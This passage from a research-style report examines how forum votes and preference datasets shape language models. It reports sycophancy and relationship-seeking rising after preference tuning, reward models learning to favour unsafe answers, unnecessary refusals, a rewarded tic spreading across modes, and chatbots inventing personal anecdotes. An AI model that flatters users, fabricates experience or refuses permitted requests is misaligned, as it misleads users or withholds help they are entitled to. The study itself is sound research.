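*VASTU* also tested how three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, judged the comments without training on the communities' votes. With plain prompts, the models rejected more than 80% of the comments the communities had valued.

Part of this result comes from the wording of the question. The researchers asked the models whether each comment was in the top 5% of its community, but half of the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally would reject nearly every comment. Asking the models to consider Schwartz's list of values, or to reason step by step, reduced the rejection rate by nearly 30 percentage points.

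But the prompted models were also bad at telling the comments apart. GPT-4o did best, with an AUROC of 0.62 when given the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. Two much smaller models trained on the votes scored 0.70 and 0.71 with the same information. Newer models have since replaced all three prompted models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The kinds of mistake are probably more useful to know than the rate. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors, ten from each community, and sorted them into six types:

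- **Wrong community norm:** it dismissed in-jokes on gaming forums as irrelevant.
- **"More effort is better":** it treated short, punchy comments as low quality.
- **Missing context:** it called replies unclear because it couldn't see the rest of the thread.
- **Wrong standard of evidence:** it was too strict or too lenient, and sometimes approved of comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.
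- **Humour and sarcasm:** it took jokes literally or dismissed them.
- **Swearing:** it penalized profanity that wasn't aimed at anyone.

The model sometimes valued evidence and humour more than voters did and sometimes less, but in the other four types of mistake it always rejected something that voters had liked. The researchers suspect that safety training taught the model to prefer sanitized comments, though they didn't test this. If so, a developer who uses an LLM judge instead of a community's votes replaces some of the community's norms with the judge's.

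The judge is sometimes right to disagree with the votes. In the study of 16,000 highly upvoted comments, GPT-4o rated 135 as deserving downvotes, even though the prompt included the fact that they were popular. According to its explanations, 83 of these contained offensive language or personal attacks. A model that perfectly predicted the votes on those comments would have learned that some communities reward insults.

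### Manner or value?

Park and colleagues distinguish a community's norms from its values, the deeper ideals behind them. Many of the differences between communities seem to be in norms of manners rather than in values. The researchers studied people who posted in both r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for risky trades and crude language, and the calmer r/stocks. The same people were more formal, polite and supportive on r/stocks, and joked less, though their beliefs presumably didn't change between forums.

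In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets who disliked its culture started r/wallstreetbetsnew. Voters on the new forum began to reward supportive comments more and humour less, while voters on the original forum moved in the opposite direction. A model trained on r/wallstreetbets after the split would have learned from voters who favoured jokes more than before, partly because some of the members who disliked the culture had left.

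Li and colleagues compared style and values more directly by giving their model only some of the attributes. Its accuracy was 83.7% with none, 84.5% with the nine style attributes, and 84.4% with the ten values. On r/humor, style added 4.5 percentage points and values only 1.3. On r/Conservative, either set added 0.9 points and using both added no more than that, so the two sets seem to have captured the same information.

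This doesn't show that style and values matter about equally, because the rewriting method changes how a comment is worded but keeps its message the same. A comment that advises someone to leave their husband still does so at all five levels of "tradition". For values, the method therefore mostly measures the effect of a tone that suggests the value, and it can't detect whether voters would have preferred the opposite advice.

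Measures of style and tone can miss political differences between communities. People who posted on both r/republican and r/democrats barely changed their style between the two, and both communities' preferences for humour and support rose around the 2020 election and then fell. The communities are similar in tone, but their members disagree about what the government should do, and none of the attributes in either study measures that disagreement.

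A style can also be a proxy for something a community values. Voters on r/AskHistorians probably favor long answers because they value thoroughness, and thorough answers are hard to keep short. A model that learns only the preference for length will write long answers whether or not they are thorough.

One way to tell a difference in manner from a difference in values is to ask whether rewriting the same answer would satisfy both groups. The r/AskHistorians answer about the fall of Rome could become a short r/explainlikeimfive answer with its main claims intact, so most of that disagreement is about manner. But if someone asks whether to invite an abusive mother to their wedding, voters on r/raisedbynarcissists might favour a warm answer that supports leaving her out, while voters on a forum that puts family unity first might favour an equally warm answer that urges forgiveness. Learning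 the right tone for both forums would not settle which advice a model should give.

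## What different communities accept as evidence

Communities differ in what they accept as a good reason to believe an answer. A historian on r/AskHistorians cites the books that support a claim, a programmer on Stack Overflow posts code that runs, and a member of a support forum describes what happened to them. A model can apply one community's standard when another's is appropriate, as GPT-4o did in the *VASTU* tests.

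### What counts as support

Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world’s largest historical outreach project*, interviewed moderators and members of r/AskHistorians and summarised its rules. Answers must be original, in-depth and comprehensive, with no jokes, anecdotes or reliance on sources like Wikipedia. Writers have to supply their sources only if someone asks, though many include them unprompted. The forum gives some members "flair", a coloured label that marks them as experts in an area. According to the American Historical Association (2016), members earn flair through the quality of three answers on the forum, regardless of their degrees.

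On r/AskDocs, professional standing counts for more. Doctors can get a "Physician" tag by submitting their credentials to the moderators, as *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* explains, and *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* notes that members of the public can answer too. Readers may trust a two-sentence answer because of the tag beside it. Stanford's SHP dataset has 7,219 pairs from r/AskDocs but omits the tags. A model trained on these pairs gets examples of short, confident, unsourced answers that readers preferred, without the tags that may explain why.

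On Stack Overflow, the best evidence for an answer is that the code works when the asker tries it. A model trained on the votes is shown the code but not what happens when someone runs it.

People in support forums use personal experience as evidence. *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety* (Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues, 2026) collected top-ranked comments from r/mentalhealth. One commenter said that forcing themselves to socialise had made it easier over time. Another recalled a misdiagnosis from years earlier and urged the poster to keep seeking further evaluation. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* found that Reddit users often answered from their own perspective and noted that other people's experience might differ. But a chatbot has no medical history, so if it learns to support its advice this way,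 it has to make one up. Such stories would break the rules of r/legaladvice even if they were true, because it bans personal anecdotes.

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". SHP doesn't record deltas, so the preferred reply in a pair is the one the audience liked, whether or not it persuaded the poster. Moderators remove direct replies that don't challenge the poster's view. Nearly every reply in the 41,646 pairs from this forum therefore disagrees with the poster, and a model can't learn from them to tell when a poster is right.

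### Removal, votes and acceptance

Communities enforce their standards in three ways. Moderators remove answers, voters rank the rest, and on some sites the asker picks one. Preference pairs built from scores record only the votes.

Gilbert obtained the full log of one r/AskHistorians thread, including the deleted comments. The question, about a set of wartime photographs, received 15,023 upvotes and 723 comments, and moderators removed all but 39 of the comments. Most of the deleted comments did not try to answer the question. When the thread had 594 comments, a moderator counted 534 that asked or complained about the deletions. Only two direct replies to the question survived, a reminder of the rules and the answer, and moderators wrote both. SHP leaves out moderators' comments, so this thread could not have supplied any pairs. SHP also excludes posts marked as adult content, as this one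 was.

The r/AskHistorians moderators gave Gilbert three reasons for not letting votes decide which answers are good. Most voters lack the expertise to judge an answer, votes reflect voters' biases, and early comments get more votes whatever their quality. In the forum's 2016 census, only 20% of respondents had a history degree or were studying for one. One expert described reaching a question a few hours late and finding what he considered a C-minus answer, by someone who had perhaps read a chapter on the subject in college. It already had 30 or 40 upvotes, and he thought only eight or ten people would see his better one. Members seem to accept strict moderation, since 91.6% of census respondents thought it was about right. The moderators' decisions about which answers to remove are probably better evidence of what the forum values than votes are.

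Some medical forums leave much more to voters. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions, where the rules ask members to report harmful advice but add that "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported". Honest mistakes therefore stay visible unless members downvote them. A losing answer gets the same label whether it comes from r/AskHistorians, where it has usually met a scholarly standard, or from a skin forum, where it may simply be wrong.

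An accepted answer reflects only the asker's judgment, which can go out of date. According to a definition quoted in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019), not every asker returns to accept an answer, and those who do may not change their choice when a better one arrives. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that votes on Stack Overflow did not influence which answers were accepted, although code length helped distinguish accepted answers from the rest.

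Voters seem to follow the askers. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 250 Stack Exchange communities with 23 million votes and found that people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker accepted it than before. The answer's text was normally the same, so the tick that marks acceptance probably attracted votes. Some of the asker's opinion therefore reaches the scores in *SHP-2*, even though that dataset leaves out the accepted mark. A developer can't tell whether a vote came from someone who had tested the answer or someone who had noticed the tick.

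### Do votes track accuracy?

The SHP researchers warn that voters may not prefer the more factual answer, and they note that most Reddit comments cite nothing. They name r/AskHistorians as an exception, but a citation doesn't guarantee accuracy. To find out whether votes help identify accurate answers, researchers need to compare the accuracy of high-scoring and lower-scoring answers.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) checked 1,429 Stack Overflow answers about Java security against a list of known weaknesses, such as outdated encryption, and labelled 644 (45%) insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones 5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), and a few very popular answers probably raised the average. This isn't good evidence that voters preferred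 insecure code. It is safer to conclude that an answer's score is almost no help in judging whether its code is secure.

Acceptance was no better a guide to security. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 (again 45%) were insecure. Reputation wasn't much better. Of the 208 answers by trusted users, the site's term for members with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure.

These answers often did what the asker wanted, but that didn't show they were secure. When an app refuses to connect because it can't confirm a server's identity, a programmer can switch off the check. The error disappears, but an attacker can now impersonate the server. The researchers found 32 answers with nearly identical code of this kind. Askers had accepted 13 of them, and only one warned against using the code in a finished product.

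Several of the flawed answers dated from 2008 and 2009 and used methods that experts did not find to be broken until 2011 or 2012. The people who upvoted them may have been right at the time, but a model can still learn from their votes. The sample included only code that appeared in more than one answer, so the 45% may not hold for all security advice on the site.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) reported that insecure answers with a security warning scored higher than those without one. This is encouraging if voters were rewarding the warning, but popular answers may instead attract more readers who notice the flaw and point it out.

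For other subjects, the best comparison comes from Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired people with degrees in seven fields to compare answers to questions from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians. When both answers came from people, the experts chose the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time on average, against 50% expected by chance. The figure was 80% in history, 76.7% in biology, 50% in physics and 40% in computing, but history had only five pairs and the other fields about ten each, so these differences may mean little. The experts were also judging clarity and other aspects of quality as well as accuracy, and they often disagreed with one another. Upvotes seem to be a weak indicator of what experts think.

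The experts also compared popular human answers with answers from GPT-3, which is much older than current models. They preferred GPT-3's answers in 61.8% of comparisons on average, but in only 24.4% of those about history. The human answers about history were by far the longest. They presumably came from r/AskHistorians, whose moderators had left them up. This result fits the moderators' belief that removing bad answers improves quality more than voting does, although the history questions may also have been harder for GPT-3.

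Health studies mostly check only the top answer. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues had three dermatologists examine 300 posts from the two skin forums, each with a photograph and the most upvoted diagnosis. In 31% of cases, that diagnosis matched none of the dermatologists' own. The dermatologists rated the comments' accuracy at 3.28 out of 5 on average. But all three agreed on only 52.3% of the posts, because a patient's photograph is often not enough for a diagnosis. Some of the mismatches may therefore not be errors.

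Takizawa and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about r/mentalhealth. Across 1,065 posts, top-ranked comments most often advised seeking professional help, and most kinds of advice agreed with clinical guidelines. Agreement was weaker in crises, where comments sometimes lacked urgency. The researchers compared *types* of advice with the guidelines, which is a lenient test. For example, guidelines recommend medication for some people, but a particular comment about medication can still be wrong.

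Neither health study graded the comments lower down the page, so we can't tell whether voters picked out the good advice or most of the advice was about as good. The quality of advice on Reddit can vary. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* compared Reddit with two other sites in 2016, and Reddit received both the most top ratings for quality (33) and the most bottom ratings (7).

### Why a weaker answer can win

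People who can't check an answer's facts tend to judge it by the features they can see. Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations from their experts and 50 from non-expert paid workers who had compared answers in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the workers 20 times. Experts were also twice as likely to base their decision on whether an answer was complete, while the workers more often considered whether it was concise or gave specific details. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions. Most forum voters are probably more like the workers than the experts.

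Length and position also predict votes. *The Myopia of Crowds* found that important predictors included an answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words. Both mattered more when there were more answers to read. These correlations don't establish that length causes approval.

*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) reports an experiment on how an answer's position affects whether people choose it. The researchers asked paid workers to choose the most correct answer to questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English. One group saw the answers in random order, with invented scores that ran from highest to lowest. When there were eight answers, these workers chose one from the top half of the list 68% of the time. The invented scores had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted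 for position. On real Stack Exchange sites, where better answers are supposed to rise, votes followed position in much the same way when there were two answers. When there were eight, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, so quality may have played some part.

*The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which surface details of an answer influenced whether people chose secure or insecure code.

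It is harder to show that a confident tone wins votes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) studied health-related Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write and vote on. The researchers' LLM-assisted checks disagreed with voters about correctness for 14.0% of the notes rated "Helpful", but only 5.5% of those rated "Not Helpful". Some of the notes that voters approved cited sources that didn't support the claim, or distorted what the source said. The researchers suspect that voters reward fluent writing over rigour, but they didn't test this by changing how fluent a note was.

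### One question in two forums

Suppose someone writes, "I've taken sertraline for three weeks and I feel no better. Should I stop?" Sertraline is a common antidepressant. On r/AskDocs, voters might reward an answer like this from someone with a physician's tag:

> Three weeks is too early to judge, since it usually takes four to six. It's best not to stop suddenly, because that can cause dizziness and nausea. It's worth talking to your prescriber about how you're doing, and if you're having thoughts of harming yourself, it's important to get help today. I can't say whether the dose is right without knowing your history.

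On r/mentalhealth, this might do better:

> I'm not a doctor, but I was where you are. Week three was awful and I nearly binned the packet. Around week six I noticed I'd cooked dinner without having to talk myself into it. It never worked for my sister, so everyone's different. I'd ring your doctor before you stop. I'm glad you asked.

Both writers give the same main advice without citing anything. One supports it with the tag, the other with the story. Training a model on votes from either forum would do little to teach it to name a source.

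The doctor is unsure about this patient's dose, while the other writer is unsure whether one person's recovery is much of a guide to anyone else's. Both habits are useful for a chatbot, but Reddit votes tend to favour unqualified answers, so training could weaken them. A chatbot could truthfully make the doctor's admission, because it doesn't know the patient's history, but it could not truthfully tell the story about week six as its own.

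Neither forum is likely to teach a model to say "I don't know" and stop. People who don't know the answer can scroll past the question, and r/AskHistorians would delete a comment that said only that. A chatbot, however, has to reply to everyone. The surviving answer in Gilbert's thread is a better example for a model. Its author explained that photographs alone reveal little and guessed that the soldiers were Americans in Korea. He had found no research on the subject in Korea, so he described what historians knew about Japan.

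## Where major preference datasets contradict one another

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model, although the people who chose between the answers were in very different situations. Some were voting on a forum, some were trying out chatbots, and some were doing a paid job. If one group rewards jokes and another penalizes them, the combined data gives the model contradictory lessons. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven widely used datasets to find out where this happens. Most of their results concern five of them:

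| Dataset | Who chose | Where the answers came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit (from *SHP-2*) | Forum voters | Other forum members |
| LMArena | Visitors judging answers to their own prompts | Pairs of chatbots |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's paid workers | Anthropic's early models |
| PRISM | A demographically diverse group of participants | 21 language models |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in several countries | One model, asked for four answers with diverse values |

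LMArena is an earlier name for Arena, and HH-RLHF is the data that Bai and colleagues collected. The other two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety, and the mixture of preference pairs used to train Tulu 3, an open model. To focus on matters of taste and judgement, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

### From answer pairs to readable features

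Movva and colleagues compared answers without deciding in advance which features to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtracted answer B's list from answer A's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret it because no single number stands for a recognisable feature, such as a joke.

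To make each list of differences readable, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns a limited set of features and rebuilds each list from a few of them. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. With so few, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it, negative if answer B does, and zero if it doesn't apply.

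The researchers then gave GPT-5 five pairs with extreme values of a feature and asked it to describe the difference. To check the description, they had GPT-5-mini apply it to 300 other pairs, and they dropped the feature if the results didn't match its values better than chance. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. The average correlation was only 0.33, so a description like "uses informal language" only roughly describes what a feature detects.

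Finally, they estimated how each feature is related to people's choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the logistic function, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and α is a constant. β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, and γ accounts for length, so that a feature doesn't seem predictive just because longer answers tend to have it.

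The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that answer A wins when it has more of the feature, minus its chance when answer B has more. Because they randomized the order of the answers, the effect is about twice the win rate's distance from 50%. An effect of +10 points means that an answer with the feature wins about 55% of the time against an equally long answer without it, and an effect of −31 points means it wins about 34.5% of the time.

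The readable features explain some datasets much better than others. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a model using only these features scored 0.700 at predicting LMArena votes, and a full reward model scored 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features miss most of what predicted the paid workers' choices. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of them matched at least one feature active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

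### What a dataset can measure

A dataset can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair take the same view, whether secular or traditional, people's choices can't show which view they favour. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs *measurable preferences*. If a feature also predicts which answer people chose, it is an *expressed preference*. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and answers, so a developer can check them before paying anyone to choose.

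Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) deliberately targets topics on which people disagree. Its answers came from 21 models, so they often differ in whether the model engages at all, as when one discusses abortion and another declines. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model that had been told to vary its values, so they differ more in what they recommend, such as a luxury option or a cheap one.

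None of the 25 readable features in the Reddit data describes a refusal, presumably because people who don't want to answer a question just don't comment. Reddit votes therefore provide almost no evidence about when a chatbot should refuse.

An earlier audit, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), classified the values in several preference datasets and found that seeking information and knowledge dominated, while prosocial and pro-democratic values were underrepresented. It didn't examine whether the two answers in a pair differed in these values, but answers can't differ very often in a value that seldom appears. Such gaps probably carry over into the finished model. *DCRM* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after preference tuning and found that they generally changed in proportion to the differences within the training pairs.

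### What Reddit voters reward

These are some of the effects in the Reddit data:

| Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| General advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 |
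| Slang or informal language | +7 |
| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |
| A curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3 |

Jokes have a tiny effect of +3 points, so a joke beats a serious answer of the same length about 51.5% of the time. This effect may well be due to chance, since only 12 of the 25 features had statistically significant effects and 15 had larger effects than jokes.

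Anecdotes have a positive effect in one row, and leaving them out does in another. This is probably because Reddit contains many communities. The researchers took up to 1,000 pairs from each subreddit, and the *VASTU* results showed that forums differ over first-person language. An average across all of them may not describe any particular forum.

The researchers also kept only pairs where the winning comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. For PRISM, where people ranked up to four answers, they compared only the best with the worst. These rules remove close contests, which probably makes the effects larger, so the direction of an effect is safer to compare between datasets than its size.

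### Preferences that reverse

Each dataset has its own features, so comparing them directly is hard. Movva and colleagues therefore picked 12 general features, took 10,000 random pairs of answers from each dataset, and had GPT-5-mini judge which answer in each pair showed more of each feature. They left out any feature that appeared in less than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

Several preferences reversed between datasets, generally with Reddit and LMArena voters on one side and people in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis, while PRISM participants penalized that tone more than any other feature examined. Critical answers that emphasized harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community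 Alignment.

People across the datasets tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, answers written in prose instead of a list won only about 26% of the time (an effect of −48 points). On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text had an effect of +19 points. The researchers chose the 12 features partly because they looked interesting, so the results can't show what share of all preferences would reverse.

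A separate audit, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this account. It used a language model to mark which answer showed more of each trait on a prepared list. It found that PRISM participants and LMArena voters both preferred longer, more confident and more factually correct answers, but that PRISM participants preferred more polite and less casual language. The five traits LMArena voters rewarded most were structured formatting, length, factual correctness, examples and confidence. Casual language wasn't among them, so this audit is better evidence that PRISM participants dislike informality than that LMArena voters like it.

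Both audits rely on LLM judges, which can disagree about tone. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with two people on ten traits, it picked the same answer 94% of the time on average when all three thought the trait applied. But both people were on the research team, and the traits didn't include humour or casual language. In another test, the researchers asked two other judges whether GPT-5.1 Chat was more casual than GPT-4o. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements came to 0.03 and Claude Haiku 4.5's to 0.63. A different judge could therefore change the apparent size of a preference for informality. The result for PRISM is more secure because the two audits used different judges, and the sparse autoencoder also found that a neutral, formal tone did well there (+9).

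### The conflict over refusals

Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature on LMArena. The datasets point in different directions on requests that a model might be expected to turn down:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
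| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the model had usually been right to refuse. The published examples are mostly requests for sexual or grotesque fiction. One chatbot declined and the other wrote the story, which the voter nearly always chose. The penalty for avoiding sexual content remained when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so voters weren't only reacting to refusals. But a similar feature, producing explicit content instead of refusing, had an effect of only +1, so the evidence on sexual content is less consistent than the evidence on refusals.

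Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the penalty more directly by training a classifier to find refusals in about 50,000 pairs from the site. Answers that refused for ethical reasons won 8% of their comparisons, lost 51% and tied the rest. Technical refusals, in which the model lacked the ability to help (for example, because it had no access to current prices), won 16%, and ordinary answers won 36%. After controlling for model and answer length, Pasch estimated the penalty at about 37 percentage points for an ethical refusal and about 21 for a technical one.

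This effect is much stronger than the one Movva and colleagues found, even though they also left out ties. Their refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, while an LLM judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature probably includes milder cases that voters minded less.

Many of the refusals that voters disliked may have been unnecessary. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the others, but still lost 43% of the time. Voters seem to object to justified refusals as well as overcautious ones, though less strongly.

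LMArena's voters also choose their own prompts, and people who want to test a chatbot's limits may be more likely to use the site. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) treats the decision to send a risky prompt as one that can depend on how models refuse. The votes on refusals therefore come from people who wanted the answer, and none from anyone it might harm.

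To find out how these votes affect training, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. It picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions, where random guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal was marked as preferred. A model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on the safety questions, and its accuracy on other questions, including maths and following instructions, barely changed.

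A developer can therefore correct much of the problem by changing a small part of the data. But the researchers did this by replacing the voters' choices with their own judgement of what a chatbot should refuse, and the altered model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

Swapping the same 1,000 labels also changes how Arena ranks chatbots. The Elo ratings of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A model may have a lower rating partly because it refuses more requests.

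### Are these differences of values?

The people who labeled these datasets had different tasks, so their choices could conflict even if they shared the same values. The same person could pick out harmful answers for Anthropic and later vote for a lurid story on LMArena without any change in values. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert lists as an open question whether paid workers follow their instructions or their own values. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as people's underlying preferences.

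Jokes also serve a different purpose on a forum than in a chatbot's reply. A Reddit reader can enjoy a one-liner and still find a serious answer in another comment. An Anthropic worker who got a joke from one model had only the other model's answer as an alternative. The sparse autoencoder receives only the answers, not the prompts, so it can't distinguish a joke made in reply to a joke from one made in reply to a medical question.

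The word "uncertainty" also covers different behaviour in different datasets. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting had an effect of −14 points, but these answers came from early models that often sounded confused or failed to address the question. The workers may have wanted a more useful answer rather than a more confident one, but a reward model can't distinguish these motives, and the researchers warn that it may learn to avoid admitting doubt. PRISM participants penalized uncertain answers (−10) and refusals to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14), but they also penalized definitive opinions (−8). They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the topic without taking sides.

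Community Alignment provides the clearest example of why these numbers shouldn't be read as measures of annotators' values. Emphasizing environmental sustainability had an effect of −34 points, but about 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so widespread hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest a simpler one, that annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice. When someone asked what to wear to a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting an outfit or buying one second-hand for the sake of the planet. When someone else wanted help building a first website, the losing answer recommended hosting companies that use renewable energy. The model had been told to express diverse values and did so where they weren't relevant. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize sustainability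 in answers about energy policy, where it is relevant.

All these effects are correlations. Answers with emojis may also be friendlier or better organised, and voters may be responding to those qualities. To find out whether two groups have different preferences, researchers need to show both groups the same answers.

In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues found that they all rewarded much the same traits, but to different degrees. On their scale, the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. These differences are small compared with the reversals between datasets, which suggests that differences in prompts, answers and instructions explain a good deal of those reversals. But experts and non-experts hired for the same project differ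 less than r/AskHistorians and LMArena do, so those two communities might agree less even if they judged the same answers.

Annotators in Community Alignment wrote their own prompts but had the same instructions and the same source of answers. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each annotator who had judged enough conversations. Annotators differed most on a matter of style, whether an answer used prose or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. The researchers slightly improved their predictions of a person's other choices by learning this one preference from up to 16 of that person's conversations.

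Some of the divisions look more like differences in values. The effect of mentioning sustainability differed significantly with annotators' politics and country. Several other effects also differed significantly, including that of offering cultural or spiritual reflections, which varied with politics. Most people disliked the sustainability answers, perhaps because they were irrelevant, but politics affected how much they disliked them. Even that difference may reflect people with different politics asking about different things.

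Some recorded choices may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked, particularly about values. When the researchers removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two preference datasets, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Two datasets could therefore appear to disagree about harm partly because one dataset's annotators were less consistent.

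The conflict over refusals is harder to attribute to phrasing, though better wording seems to help a little. Pasch found that the win rate of ethical refusals rose by 9 points for each standard deviation of length. Answers that gave an ethical warning and then helped anyway won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, while outright refusals won 4%. But the answers with warnings did better mainly because the user still got what they asked for. If a user wants a sexual story and the developer thinks the model shouldn't write it, no wording of the refusal will satisfy them both.

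## How a community's preferences change a model's character

A reward model only scores responses. People's preferences become part of a chatbot's character when preference tuning makes the language model more often use features that score highly, including in conversations unlike the ones people voted on.

### From a rewarded feature to a habit

If answers with a joke score slightly higher than answers without one, preference tuning makes jokes slightly more likely, the next batch of answers contains more of them, and the process repeats. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the result that this process approximates:

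new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model jokes in 10% of its answers, a joke adds 0.5 to the score, and β is 4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the joking answer about 62% of the time. Tuning multiplies the odds of a joke by e², or about 7.4, so this fairly mild preference leads the model to joke in about 45% of its answers. The outcome depends on the starting model as well as the votes. If the model had joked in only 1% of its answers before tuning, the same tuning would have raised the figure to only about 7%.

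OpenAI found a real case in 2026, after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins for no good reason. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced the habit to the training of "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. That training had given unusually high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

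OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other modes. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* quotes the company's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to curb it.

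In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of how people's choices turn into a model's habits. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on choices that PRISM participants had made in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models, two trained on the PRISM choices and two not, without knowing which was which.

The participants preferred the tuned models, which also behaved differently. An LLM judge scored the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10:

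| Trait | Change in tuned models | Change in people's rating (0–100) per extra point of the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, claiming shared experiences) | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

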